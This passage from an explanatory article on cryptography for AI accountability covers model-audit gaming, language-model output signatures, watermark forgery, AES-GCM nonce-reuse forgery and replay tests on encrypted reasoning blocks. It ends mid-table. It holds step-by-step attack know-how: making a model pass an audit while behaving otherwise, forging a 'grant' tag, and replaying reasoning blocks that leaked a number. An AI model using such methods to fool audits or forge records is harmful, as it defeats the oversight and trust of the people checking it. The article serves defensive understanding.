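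In experiments on six public datasets, the researchers tried to minimize real-world accuracy by giving the near-copies the wrong label, instead of always "deny", and flipping labels in the rest of the training data. They report that one model scored over 99% in the audit but under 30% on new cases from the same source. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair in the audit, although its real decisions depended almost entirely on sex. Standard statistical tests for a mismatch between the training and audit data don't help much, because the provider can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two look alike. Most of this evidence comes from decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

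The researchers found that six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They judged several of these vulnerable because the schemes suggest that auditors could use public datasets, which a provider would already know.

To repair accuracy and fairness audits, the auditor draws fresh test cases only after the provider has committed to its model. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 cases, and passes the model if it errs on at most 7% of them. By Luck and colleagues' bound, a model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Once the provider has seen the cases, the auditor can't safely reuse them to test the provider's next model.

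### The ellipse signature

Records and proofs are available only if a provider is willing to produce them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a kind of tag that is present in language models' outputs without anyone having planned it.

To choose the next token, a language model computes one logit for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. It starts from a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than v, and goes through three final steps:

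1. It *normalises* the list, rescaling it to a fixed length, which we can take to be 1. The result always lies on the surface of a sphere.
2. It multiplies each number by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β. This stretches the sphere into an ellipse (strictly, a many-dimensional ellipsoid) and shifts it.
3. It multiplies the result by a matrix W with v rows and d columns. This stretches and tilts the ellipse further and places it in the larger space of logits.

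All of a model's outputs therefore lie on one ellipse, and another model's outputs lie on a different one. For example, the list (3, 4) has length 5, so normalising it gives (0.6, 0.8). With γ = (2, 1), β = 0 and W ignored, the output is (1.2, 0.8). Dividing this output by γ and adding up the squares gives 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the point is on the ellipse. A made-up output of (1.2, 1.0) gives 0.6² + 1.0² = 1.36, so it fails the check.

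Services that reveal scores usually return log-probabilities ℓ, which differ from the logits by the same constant for every token. The verifier removes the constant by subtracting the average, an operation written C, and then reverses the last two steps:

z = ((CW)⁺Cℓ − β)/γ,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by a matrix. If z has length 1, up to rounding, the output passes. The verifier needs W, γ and β, but neither the prompt nor the rest of the model. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four openly available models, and the model that had produced an output was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test even separated the final version of one model from the last checkpoint before it.

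An outsider who wants to fake an output can try to work out the ellipse from genuine outputs. The ellipse has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients and each output gives one equation for them, so a model with d = 4,096 requires 8,394,752 outputs. If the service reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time, each output takes on the order of d queries. The prompts also have to get longer as the attacker runs out of short ones, so the total cost grows as d³ log d. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for its smallest model, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

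The attacker must then solve for the coefficients. Solving n linear equations in the usual way takes about n³ steps, and n is about d²/2 here, so the time grows as d⁶. From tests with d up to 256, Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate that solving for the coefficients of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they caution against taking such a distant estimate literally.

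The ellipse scheme's proposers claim "forgery resistance" rather than unforgeability because they have no proof that producing a new point on the ellipse requires first fitting the whole ellipse, though they know of no other way. The known attack also gets harder only as a power of d, whereas each extra bit in a MAC key doubles the work of guessing it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) objects that they showed only that the ellipse's parameters are hard to recover, which leaves open whether someone can fake an output directly.

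A forger can also avoid computing new points by saving genuine outputs, each with the token he wants ranked first, and arranging them to spell out a text the model never wrote. Each output passes the test because the ellipse, unlike the fields of a decision record, doesn't tie it to a request or a position in the text. To detect the forgery, a verifier could search for the sequence in a database of everything the provider has produced, or use a program that reconstructs prompts from log-probabilities to check whether each output fits the text before it.

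As with a MAC key, anyone who has the ellipse can both check outputs and forge them. The method also requires log-probabilities, which few commercial services reveal. The lender's "deny" comes without them, so it carries no such signature. Finlayson and colleagues agree that an ordinary MAC would be stronger if the provider were willing to add one.

### Attributing text that people have edited

When someone copies a model's answer into an e-mail, the copy doesn't include the decision record or the log-probabilities. A *watermark* is a pattern in the text itself. The provider uses a key to steer the model's random choices among plausible words, and a detector with the right key can find the pattern. If people are to hold the provider responsible for watermarked text, nobody else should be able to put the watermark on text the model didn't write.

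An ordinary digital signature hidden in the text would prevent this, but it fails if an editor changes a single character of the signed passage. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own unforgeable scheme and in an earlier one. For a watermark to survive edits, the detector has to accept some texts that the model never produced, so the usual definition of forgery no longer works.

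Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, count a text as a forgery only if the detector accepts it although it is far from every output the attacker has seen. The attacker may request as many watermarked texts as he likes and, in the public version, has the key for checking them. The scheme works on blocks of text:

1. The model writes the first block normally.
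2. The provider computes a *property-preserving hash* of the block. This is a short digest from which anyone can later tell whether another block is close to the original.
3. The provider signs the digest with an ordinary digital signature.
4. It hides the digest and signature in the model's word choices as the model writes the next block, then repeats the process for that block.
5. To check a text, the detector extracts the hidden digest and signature from each block after the first, verifies the signature, and uses the digest to test whether the preceding block is close enough to the original.

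A forger must either forge a signature on a new digest or find a very different block that matches an old signed digest. Lin and colleagues prove that neither attack works against standard signatures and hashes. The last block of a text lacks this protection because no later block contains its signature.

Two blocks are close if the Hamming distance between their bits is small. A swapped word changes a few bits, but a deleted word shifts everything after it, so the blocks no longer line up. Hamming distance also ignores meaning. In a long letter turning down Ben's application, changing "deny" to "grant" alters very few bits, so the letter still passes as the lender's. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness can determine who is responsible for an edited text, so their detector can also recover the original wording of the signed blocks and let a reader see the changes.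 The lender should still use an ordinary signature for the decision itself, and a one-word answer is too short to hold a watermark.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much editing a watermark can survive if it works by hiding a coded string of symbols in the output. If each symbol can take q values, an attacker who replaces every symbol with a random one changes a fraction 1 − 1/q of them on average, since the new symbol sometimes matches the old. The result is a random string with no trace of the watermark, so a detector that accepted it would also accept unmarked content. No such watermark can therefore reliably survive changes to more than that fraction, which is half for bits and three quarters for symbols with four values. The paper also constructs codes that work at any rate below the limit,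 as long as the attacker changes each symbol independently.

The limit applies to the hidden symbols, and an edit that looks small can change many of them. When Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images carrying a recent watermark, about half of the hidden bits flipped and the detector could no longer read the code, although the pictures looked much the same. They expect text watermarks to be more robust, because removing one usually takes extensive rewriting. Even so, a provider can't deny generating a text just because the detector finds no watermark in it.

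## Nonces, and what happens when one is reused

A server that encrypts thousands of short decisions under one key needs a new nonce for each one. If it reuses a nonce, an eavesdropper can learn how the two messages differ and, under the most widely used form of authenticated encryption, can also forge messages. The leak is easiest to see in a scheme that hides numbers by adding secret numbers to them.

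### Masks from a chaotic system

*Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (Fagan, 2025) proposes such a scheme for *tensors*, the arrays of numbers that enter and leave a neural network. The customer and the server share a secret key k, and each message comes with a public nonce n. Both compute a mask S from k and n. The customer sends X + S instead of the input X, and the server subtracts S before running the model. The server can hide its outputs with a second mask in the same way.

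Both sides derive the mask as follows:

1. They hash the key and nonce together with a label: SHA-256("graph" ‖ k ‖ n), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins strings. They repeat this with the labels "params", "init" and "noise", which gives four subkeys.
2. The first subkey seeds the random choice of a graph, with one node for each dimension of the data and random connection strengths.
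3. The second and third subkeys determine the parameters of an update rule and each node's starting value. One possible rule is the logistic map, which replaces x with r·x(1 − x).
4. The system runs for T steps. At each step, every node applies the rule, shifts according to how its neighbours' values differ from its own, and adds noise generated from the fourth subkey.
5. The final node values make up S.

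Such a system is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow quickly. With r = 4, eight steps of the logistic map turn 0.300 into 0.448 and 0.301 into 0.719. An attacker whose guess at the key is slightly wrong should therefore get an unrelated mask, though SHA-256 would ensure that even without the chaos.

Fagan claims that the masks are unpredictable and different for every input, and that only someone with the key can prepare an input the model will process correctly. He also claims that the transformation is highly sensitive to changes in the input. In the published algorithm, however, the input never enters the chaotic system, so changing X by 0.01 changes X + S by the same amount.

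Fagan acknowledges that the scheme meets no formal definition of indistinguishability, so it lacks the kind of security proof that standard ciphers rely on. He warns against using it on repeated or easily guessed inputs without further safeguards, and recommends it as an addition to conventional encryption. He hasn't yet evaluated how well it resists attacks, and describes the validation experiments as ongoing.

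The mask also has to be much larger than the data. Most of the update rules on Fagan's list produce numbers between 0 and 1. If the lender added a mask in that range to its scores, Ana's 2 would become a number between 2 and 3, and Ben's −3 a number between −3 and −2, so anyone could still read both decisions. Ordinary ciphers avoid this problem by letting sums wrap around at a fixed limit, so that every result is equally likely whatever the message.

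### Subtracting a repeated mask

Suppose the mask is large, S = (41.7, −18.2), but a fault makes the lender's system use the same nonce for two applications. Ana's (6, 2) becomes (47.7, −16.2) and Ben's (5, 3) becomes (46.7, −15.2). An eavesdropper subtracts Ben's masked figures from Ana's, gets (1, −1), and learns that Ana earns 10,000 dollars more than Ben and owes 10,000 less. If Ana is the eavesdropper, she can subtract her own figures from her masked ones to get S, then subtract S from Ben's masked figures to read his application.

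The same happens with outputs. Under the mask (8.1, 30.6), Ana's logits (2, 0) become (10.1, 30.6) and Ben's (−3, 0) become (5.1, 30.6). Subtracting Ben's masked logits from Ana's gives (5, 0), the same difference as without the mask.

A constant mask also fails to hide what an extraction attack needs. Fagan doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from a short derivation. Suppose an attacker can submit inputs and sees only the masked score G(x) = F(x) + S, where F is the model and S stays the same. He asks about a point x and two points at equal distances on either side of it, then computes

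G(x + δ) + G(x − δ) − 2G(x)
= F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x) + (S + S − 2S)
= F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x).

The mask has cancelled, leaving the *second difference*, which measures how sharply F bends near x. For example, let F be a single ReLU unit, F(x) = 2·max(0, x − 3), with S = 17.3 and δ = 1. Around x = 3 the attacker sees 19.3, 17.3 and 17.3, and computes 19.3 + 17.3 − 34.6 = 2. Around x = 6 he sees 25.3, 21.3 and 23.3, and computes 25.3 + 21.3 − 46.6 = 0. He now knows that the function has a crease near 3 and none near 6. Carlini and colleagues used such creases to recover a network's weights.

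For the lender's linear model, he needs only first differences. G(1, 0) − G(0, 0) is 2 and G(0, 1) − G(0, 0) is −3, which are the two weights. The mask hides only the offset b. A mask that changed with the input wouldn't necessarily help, because any mask of the form S₀ + Ax also cancels in the second difference. With three unrelated masks, S₁ + S₂ − 2S₃ remains in the result, so using a new nonce for every answer restores the protection.

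### Changing a masked number without the key

An additive mask doesn't authenticate anything, even with a fresh nonce. Suppose Ben's bank masks his application and sends (46.7, −15.2). Ben intercepts the message and lowers the second number by 1.1. The server subtracts the mask S, gets (5, 1.9) and grants the loan. Ben has removed 11,000 dollars of debt from the application without knowing the mask or the key.

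As Fagan expects, an input prepared with the wrong key will probably produce a faulty answer, but the server can't detect the fault. Subtracting S from any list of numbers gives another list of numbers, and the model returns a label for it. To reject Ben's altered message, the server would need a MAC on the masked numbers and the nonce.

### When two encrypted labels agree

Stream ciphers apply the same idea to bits. They turn the key and nonce into a random-looking *keystream* and XOR it with the message. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bit strings differ and 0 where they match. The recipient XORs the result with the same keystream to recover the message.

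If the lender encrypts two labels M₁ and M₂ with the same keystream K, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

Suppose the lender pads "deny" with a space so that both labels have five characters. The XOR of two customers' ciphertexts is then all zeros if they get the same label, and 03 17 0F 17 54 in hexadecimal if one gets "grant" and the other "deny". The eavesdropper can't read either decision yet, but he can tell whether they match.

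If one customer mentions her result, an eavesdropper can work out the other decisions encrypted under the same nonce, just as with a fixed code for each label. Even if no customer does, the eavesdropper could sort 1,000 such decisions into groups of 850 and 150 and use the lender's usual approval rate to guess which group was approved. An attacker who can submit his own applications can also search for the decision boundary by checking only whether the encrypted decisions match.

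### Forging a "grant" under AES-GCM

AES-GCM (AES in Galois/Counter Mode) is an AEAD scheme that combines an AES keystream with a tag. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified it for NIST. If a nonce is reused, an attacker can compare the messages and also use their tags to work out the key that protects all the tags.

Take a record that fits into one 128-bit block and has no associated data. Its tag is

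T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ E.

Here C is the ciphertext, padded with zeros, and L encodes the lengths. H is the *authentication key*, the AES encryption of a block of zeros, so it is the same for every record under one AES key. E is another AES output, which depends on the nonce. The multiplication is in a finite field, a system of 2¹²⁸ elements in which one can divide by anything except zero. Addition in this field is XOR, so adding any value to itself gives zero.

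Suppose that in March the lender encrypts a "grant" and a "deny" of equal length under the same nonce. Böck, Zauner and colleagues (2016), in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, show how an attacker recovers H:

1. He writes down both tags: T₁ = C₁·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ E and T₂ = C₂·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ E. L is the same because the lengths match, and E is the same because the nonces match.
2. He adds the two equations. L·H and E cancel, which leaves T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H².
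3. He divides: H² = (T₁ ⊕ T₂)/(C₁ ⊕ C₂). Everything on the right travelled over the network in the open.
4. He takes the square root. In this field every element has exactly one, so he gets H.

If the records have different lengths or different associated data, the attacker has to solve a polynomial equation of higher degree, which gives a short list of candidates for H. A second repeated nonce usually lets the attacker identify the right one. Antoine Joux described the attack in a comment on NIST's 2006 draft, a year before the standard came out. He called it the "forbidden attack" because cryptanalysts normally assume that nonces never repeat.

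Now Ben can use H against a record that the lender encrypted correctly. In October the lender denies his loan and sends ciphertext C and tag T under a new nonce, with his application number as associated data. Ben knows that C contains "deny", so he computes the difference D between the two labels, 03 17 0F 17 54 followed by zeros, and sends the branch

C′ = C ⊕ D and T′ = T ⊕ D·H².

The branch decrypts C′ and reads "grant". Only the ciphertext term of the tag changes, so the correct tag for C′ differs from T by exactly D·H², and T′ passes the check. Ben never learned the AES key or the new value of E. With H he could also change the application number, because the associated data enters the tag through the same kind of multiplication.

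We can check the arithmetic with small numbers, using remainders modulo 101 and ordinary addition in place of XOR. Let H² = 81 and L·H = 9. In March, E = 50, and ciphertexts 23 and 30 have tags 3 and 65. The attacker computes (65 − 3)/(30 − 23) = 62/7, which is 81 modulo 101 because 7 × 81 = 567 leaves a remainder of 62. In October, E = 77, and ciphertext 60 has tag 98. The attacker adds 5 to the ciphertext and 5 × 81 to the tag, which gives ciphertext 65 and tag 99. The branch computes 65 × 81 + 9 + 77, gets a remainder of 99, and accepts.

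In January 2016, Böck and colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 web servers that repeated nonces, including servers for sites of Visa, the Polish banking association and the German stock exchange. Sixty-six devices sent one particular value twice before switching to a counter, and 23 always sent zero. The researchers suspect that on some devices the random number generator failed and the software ignored the error, so it sent whatever was in memory. Most of the owners they contacted didn't reply.

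### How soon random nonces run out

A system that works correctly can also repeat a nonce by chance if it chooses nonces at random. NIST requires that the probability of ever using the same nonce and key on two different messages be at most 2⁻³², and considers this almost as important as keeping the key secret. With random nonces of 96 bits, the usual length, this limits the lender to 2³² messages per key. That many messages form about 2⁶³ pairs, and the two nonces in a pair match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so the probability of a repeat is about 2⁻³³.

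A service that makes 10,000 decisions a second reaches 2³² messages in 429,497 seconds, just under five days. It would need a new key about 73 times a year. The limit applies to the combined messages of all servers that share the key, so adding servers doesn't make the key last longer.

The limit is still in force. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) restates it and reports that participants at two workshops called it a significant problem. Comments on NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026, before NIST had drafted the revised standard. NIST proposes a wider variant, wGCM, with a 256-bit block cipher and 192-bit nonces. It suggests a limit of 2⁶⁴ messages per key, which would keep the probability of a repeated random nonce below 2⁻⁶⁴. At 10,000 decisions a second, the lender would reach that limit after 58 million years.

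Shorter random nonces are far riskier. In the version of the web's TLS protocol that Böck and colleagues studied, 32 bits of the nonce stay fixed for each connection and the other 64 can change. If a server chooses those 64 bits at random, the probability of a repeat after 2³² messages is 39%. They found about 70,000 servers with random-looking nonces. They considered an attack unlikely because it would probably take terabytes of data over one connection, but they still recommended using counters instead.

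### Counters, longer nonces and AES-GCM-SIV

The table compares four ways to supply nonces. The first three use AES-GCM or a scheme built on it. The last uses AES-GCM-SIV, a related scheme that tolerates some nonce reuse.

| Method | Messages per key | Likely cause of a repeat | What an attacker gains from a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Up to 2⁶⁴ per device | Reset counter, or two servers with the same device number | XOR of the two messages, and forgeries under the whole key |
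| Random 96-bit nonce | 2³² | Chance, or a faulty random number generator | XOR of the two messages, and forgeries under the whole key |
| Extended random nonce | Far more than 2³², depending on the scheme | Faulty random number generator | XOR of the two messages, and forgeries under one derived key |
| AES-GCM-SIV with random nonces | 2⁶⁴, at up to 128 KiB each | Chance, or a faulty random number generator | Whether the two messages are equal |

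A counter never repeats as long as nobody resets it. NIST suggests using the first 32 bits of the nonce to identify the device and the other 64 to count its messages. The difficulty is keeping the count when the server loses power. Suppose a server makes 10,000 decisions a second, saves its counter once a minute, and loses power just before the next save. If it restarts from the saved value, it will repeat some 600,000 nonces. NIST's remedy is for the server to save a value ahead of the current one, so that after a crash it skips some numbers instead of reusing them. If the server can't recover its place, it has to stop encrypting until it gets a new key.

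Gueron, who proposed one of the extended-nonce schemes, notes that many systems choose nonces at random because tracking a counter is burdensome or error-prone. But random nonces also weaken AES-GCM in other ways. Preuß Mattsson calculates in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that AES-GCM with random nonces provides less than 128 bits of security, even with a perfect random number generator.

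*Extended nonces* let the sender keep choosing nonces at random, with a negligible risk of chance repeats. The sender draws a longer random value, of 192 bits for example, derives a new key from the main key and some or all of that value, and runs AES-GCM with the derived key. NIST lists three such proposals: AES-XGCM, DNDK-GCM and XAES-256-GCM. If a faulty generator does repeat the whole nonce, the attacker can recover an authentication key as before, but can use it only on records under the same derived key.

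Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, instead make the keystream depend on the message:

1. The sender derives one key for authentication and another for encryption from the main key and the nonce.
2. He combines the associated data and the plaintext using the authentication key, adds the nonce, and encrypts the result. This is the tag.
3. He uses the tag as the starting point of the keystream and encrypts the plaintext with it.

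When a nonce repeats, "grant" and "deny" have different tags and therefore different keystreams, so XORing their ciphertexts no longer reveals anything. The attacker also can't solve for the authentication key, because the sender encrypts the combined value instead of adding a mask to it.

Reusing a nonce still reveals when two messages are identical, because the same nonce, associated data and label produce the same ciphertext and tag. If a lender reused a nonce and put only the model version in the associated data, an eavesdropper could see which decisions agree. Adding the application number makes two customers' records look different even when the nonce and label are the same. The leak then remains only when the lender decides the same application more than once, as it might if an attacker kept resubmitting altered figures under one number. Gueron and colleagues advise against a fixed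 nonce for this reason and recommend random ones.

AES-GCM-SIV is slower because the sender has to process the whole message for the tag before encrypting. Gueron and colleagues estimate that it encrypts at about two thirds of the speed of AES-GCM, and that its decryption speed is within 5% of AES-GCM's for messages of several kilobytes. The difference hardly matters for a one-word decision. They suggest AES-GCM-SIV for any system that can't guarantee unique nonces, such as several servers sharing one key. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026) also describes its tolerance for reuse as limited, whereas AES-GCM allows each pair of key and nonce only one use. NIST expects a GCM variant without this weakness to be much slower, and plans to address the problem with a new type of cipher mode called an *accordion mode*.

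### Nonces in image watermarks

A provider that marks its generated images also needs nonces. Image generators of the type called latent diffusion models start from an array of random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Gaussian Shading, a watermarking method from 2024, hides a user's identity in that noise:

1. The provider gives each user a random identification number and repeats its bits many times, so that the number can survive damage to the image.
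2. It encrypts the repeated bits with the stream cipher ChaCha20, using a secret key and a 96-bit nonce.
3. In the simplest version, each encrypted bit sets the sign of one noise value. The provider draws the size of the value at random, as usual.
4. The model generates the picture from this noise.

To check a picture, the provider runs the model backwards to estimate the noise, reads the signs and decrypts them. Because the encrypted bits look random, the noise looks like ordinary noise, and nobody without the key should be able to tell that the picture has a watermark.

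Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, point out that the original proof covers only users who ever generate just one image, and that the method's designers didn't specify how to manage keys and nonces. They give a new proof for many images. In its test, an attacker must tell watermarked images from images made with truly random noise, and can request watermarked images for messages and nonces of his choice. If he never reuses a nonce and ChaCha20 is secure, he can't do noticeably better than guessing.

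When a nonce is repeated, the attacker can almost always tell whether an image is watermarked. He requests one image and estimates its noise, then estimates the noise of the image he has to judge. If the signs of the two estimates mostly match, the second image has the watermark. He can see that two encryptions agree, just as the eavesdropper could with the encrypted loan decisions. He may not need the provider's model, because a similar one can estimate the noise well enough.

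Reusing the nonce also makes a user's pictures look more alike, because they all start from noise with the same signs. Thietke and colleagues measured image quality with FID, where lower is better, and variety with LPIPS, where higher means more varied.

| Configuration | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 66.75 | 0.630 |
| Same key, new nonce for each image | 66.65 | 0.627 |
| Same key, same nonce | 68.97 | 0.547 |

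Using a new nonce for each image preserves quality and variety but makes checking slow. In an ordinary message, the sender can attach the nonce unencrypted. But a picture can lose anything attached to it, and hiding repeated copies of the nonce in the noise would create a pattern an attacker could detect. The provider therefore has to store the nonce of every image it has generated and try them all whenever it checks a picture. A billion nonces take up only 12 gigabytes, but each check could require a billion decryptions.

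PRC, a rival method that Gunn, Zhao and Song published in 2024, draws a new nonce for each image and embeds it in the picture in a form that survives damage. Thietke and colleagues find that PRC also satisfies their security definition and avoids the search through stored nonces. However, Gunn and colleagues compared PRC with Gaussian Shading's same-nonce configuration, which is insecure and gives worse image quality, so there is still no fair comparison of the two methods.

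## Key management, and the case of encrypted reasoning blocks

A fresh nonce for every message protects the lender only while its keys stay secret. Keys leak through stolen backups, departing employees and faulty software, so the lender has to plan to replace them. The difficulty of replacing a key depends on whether it is used outside the model or was used to train it.

### Replacing a key

If a thief copies the MAC key for decision records, the lender can generate a new random key, send it to the branches, and have them reject records authenticated with the old one, all in one afternoon and without changing the model.

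A pixel-shuffling key takes far longer to replace, because the network was trained on images scrambled with that key and misclassifies most images scrambled with any other. AprilPyone and Kiya accept that such a key must be easy to replace, and note that the owner can replace it by retraining the model. Retraining barely meets that condition, since each ImageNet classifier that MaungMaung and colleagues fully fine-tuned took 60 processor-hours. Until the new model is ready, the owner must either keep serving the one whose key has leaked or switch it off.

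The provider can keep the key, as in a self-driving car, or customers can send it with every request, which AprilPyone and Kiya suggest for online image-recognition services. Then the key works like a password, except that a wrong key produces a poor label instead of a refusal. Every customer of a model also has to hold the same key, so the owner can't shut out one of them without retraining the model and sending the others a new key. Giving each of 1,000 customers a different key would mean training 1,000 models, which would take 60,000 processor-hours at 60 hours per model. By comparison, storing 1,000 MAC keys of 128 bits each takes 16 kilobytes.

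### Separate keys from one master key

Keys outside the model are easy to create, so the lender can have a separate one for each purpose, customer and model. It should do so because sharing a key between purposes can break schemes that are secure on their own. Suppose the lender encrypts its decision records with AES-GCM and uses the same AES key to encrypt each application number into a reference code that it prints on letters. The reference code for application number 0 is then the encryption of a block of zeros, which is also GCM's authentication key H. Whoever receives that letter can forge records, as they could if the lender had repeated a nonce.

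Separate keys for customers and models limit what a thief gains from stealing one. With 3 purposes, 20 models and 50,000 customers, the lender would need 3 million keys, but it doesn't have to store them. It can keep one *master key* and compute each of the others with a pseudorandom function:

K = PRF(master key, "tag records | model 7 | customer 4112").

Someone who steals one derived key then learns nothing about the rest. The parts of the label need clear boundaries for the same reason that the fields of a decision record do.

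Separate keys also take longer to reach the limit on random nonces. If a service spreads 10,000 decisions a second evenly over 50,000 customers with their own keys, each AES-GCM key lasts about 680 years, compared with five days for a single shared key.

The weak point is now the master key, because a thief who has it can compute all 3 million others. Companies often keep such keys in a *hardware security module*, a sealed device that computes with a key but has no command to export it. An intruder who takes control of the lender's server can request tags from the module while he is connected, but he can't copy the key, so he can't make new tags after the lender cuts off his access.

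Storing a key in secure hardware gives less protection if the key was used to train the model, because a thief who copies the model's weights can use them to bypass or recover the key. The owner would have to seal the weights in hardware as well.

### Rotation and revocation

*Rotation* means replacing a key on a schedule, before anyone is known to have stolen it. If the lender's current key is number 7, rotation might go like this:

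1. The lender draws key 8 and sends it to the branches.
2. Its servers start tagging new records with key 8 and write the key's number in each record.
3. The branches go on accepting key 7 for a day, until the last records under it have arrived.
4. Everyone deletes key 7.

Rotation limits how many records one stolen key can affect. It doesn't protect ciphertexts that an eavesdropper has already saved, since he can still read them if he finds an old copy of key 7. It also doesn't protect against a thief who has the master key, if the lender derived keys 7 and 8 from it.

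*Revocation* means refusing a key because someone has stolen it, and it leaves no time for step 3. The branch has to reject genuine records made under key 7 along with the forgeries. It can't use dates to tell them apart, because a thief with the MAC key can write any date on a forgery. If the lender uses signatures and an outside authority timestamps them, the branch can still accept records timestamped before the theft.

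### One ciphertext, two decisions

Authenticated encryption protects two honest parties from an outsider, but it may not protect them from each other. Suppose a regulator requires a lender to deposit an encrypted record of every decision on the day it is made, and to hand over the key only if there is a complaint. The lender would like to choose later whether the record decrypts to "grant" or "deny".

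AES-GCM allows this. The lender needs a record with a one-byte decision code, 1 for "grant" and 0 for "deny", followed by a comment that nobody reads. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks two keys, A and B, and one nonce.
2. It chooses a first ciphertext block C₁ whose code decrypts to 1 under key A. That code decrypts to 0 under key B about once in 256 attempts, so the lender keeps trying new keys until it does.
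3. It writes down the tag under each key. For a record of two blocks, the tag is C₁·H³ ⊕ C₂·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ E, where H and E depend on the key.
4. It sets the two tags equal and solves for C₂, the second block. This is one linear equation with one unknown.

This example uses small numbers like those in the nonce example, with ordinary addition and remainders modulo 101. Let L = 2. Key A has H = 3, E = 20 and a keystream value of 40, and key B has H = 5, E = 71 and a keystream value of 41. A first block of 41 decrypts to 1 ("grant") under A and to 0 ("deny") under B. The tags are 22 + 9·C₂ and 55 + 25·C₂, and both equal 35 when C₂ = 80. The ciphertext (41, 80) with tag 35 is therefore valid under both keys, even though they give opposite decisions.

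The second block decrypts to gibberish under both keys, so a regulator who reads the comments would notice it. A file format with a section that viewing programs skip would hide the gibberish.

This is consistent with the security proof for AES-GCM, which assumes that the key is drawn at random and that the attacker never learns it. Here the lender chose both keys itself. AES-GCM-SIV doesn't prevent this either. A scheme has *key commitment* if nobody can find a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under two different keys. The lender can add this property by depositing a 256-bit hash of the key with each record. When the regulator later receives the key, it hashes it and checks that the result matches the deposited hash. To cheat, the lender would have to find two keys with the same hash. The hash adds 32 bytes to each record.

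Outsiders can exploit the gap only if they can guess keys. If a branch derived its key from a password, an attacker could build one message that decrypts under any of 1,000 guessed passwords, adding about one block per guess. He could then tell from the branch's reaction whether the right password was among them. If the lender instead derives the keys from a random master key, the attacker can't guess them.

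### Reasoning that the client carries

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to such models through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests to a server. They hide the reasoning from customers or show only a summary. But the server returns the full reasoning to the customer's program as a block of encrypted text, which the program sends back with its next request so the model can continue from where it stopped.

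Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, list three purposes for this arrangement:

- Confidentiality keeps competitors from using the reasoning for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. Reasoning is valuable for this. The paper cites a study in which even approximate reconstructions of hidden reasoning raised a small model's score on a mathematics test to 76.0%, from 68.4% with answers alone. Hidden reasoning may also contain harmful or private details that the final answer leaves out.
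- Integrity keeps customers from rewriting the reasoning to steer the model. The documentation for Anthropic's *extended thinking* describes the cryptographic token in each block as a check that Claude, the company's model, generated it.
- The provider doesn't have to store the reasoning between requests. Some customers also insist that the provider keep none of their data.

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption. According to Panfilov and colleagues, they contain a nonce, a tag, a ciphertext and a header, which may give the model, the version and the number of the key. For Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, the encrypted reasoning is in a field called "signature", according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested that field and found no digital signature in it (*Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). He guesses that OpenAI's blocks follow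 Fernet, an open format that combines AES with HMAC. Anthropic's blocks have 12-byte nonces, which suggests AES-GCM or a similar scheme, and Green thinks these nonces are probably a bit too short.

That remark matters more if all customers share a key, because the limit of 2³² messages for AES-GCM with random nonces of that length would then apply to the provider's whole business. A counter would prevent chance repeats, but *FlashProve-Next*, a design for checking a provider's work, avoids counters because customers could use them to measure one another's traffic. A customer who saw the counter go from 1,000,000 to 1,600,000 in a minute would know that the provider had issued 600,000 blocks in that time.

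### Green's replay tests

In May 2026 Green spent a weekend trying to tamper with the blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Changing any of the encrypted data produced an error, but the servers accepted old blocks sent back unchanged, even in a different conversation or from a different account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks from one model in a request to another, while Anthropic's did so less readily.

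A server may accept a block that the model never uses, so Green also tested whether a replayed block could affect the model's answer. He had a model reason about a social security number in one conversation, then replayed the encrypted block in a new conversation on another account. The same number appeared in the answer, although he hadn't typed it there. Most replays had no visible effect, and models usually obeyed an instruction in the original conversation to keep something secret. Green was modest about the result and said he was publishing it partly so that somebody else could take it further.

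Green concluded that the providers were probably using a single global key to encrypt and authenticate everyone's reasoning. If so, anyone who stole that key could read any block a customer had saved, even if that customer had asked the provider to retain nothing. Encryption does not hide the length and timing of the blocks, so Green also tested what these reveal.

### The wider tests of July 2026

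Panfilov and colleagues extended the tests to Google and to many more models. In early July 2026 they found that blocks from all three providers worked across conversations and across users. Compatibility between models varied:

| Provider | Which models could use a block |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any model tested, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks |
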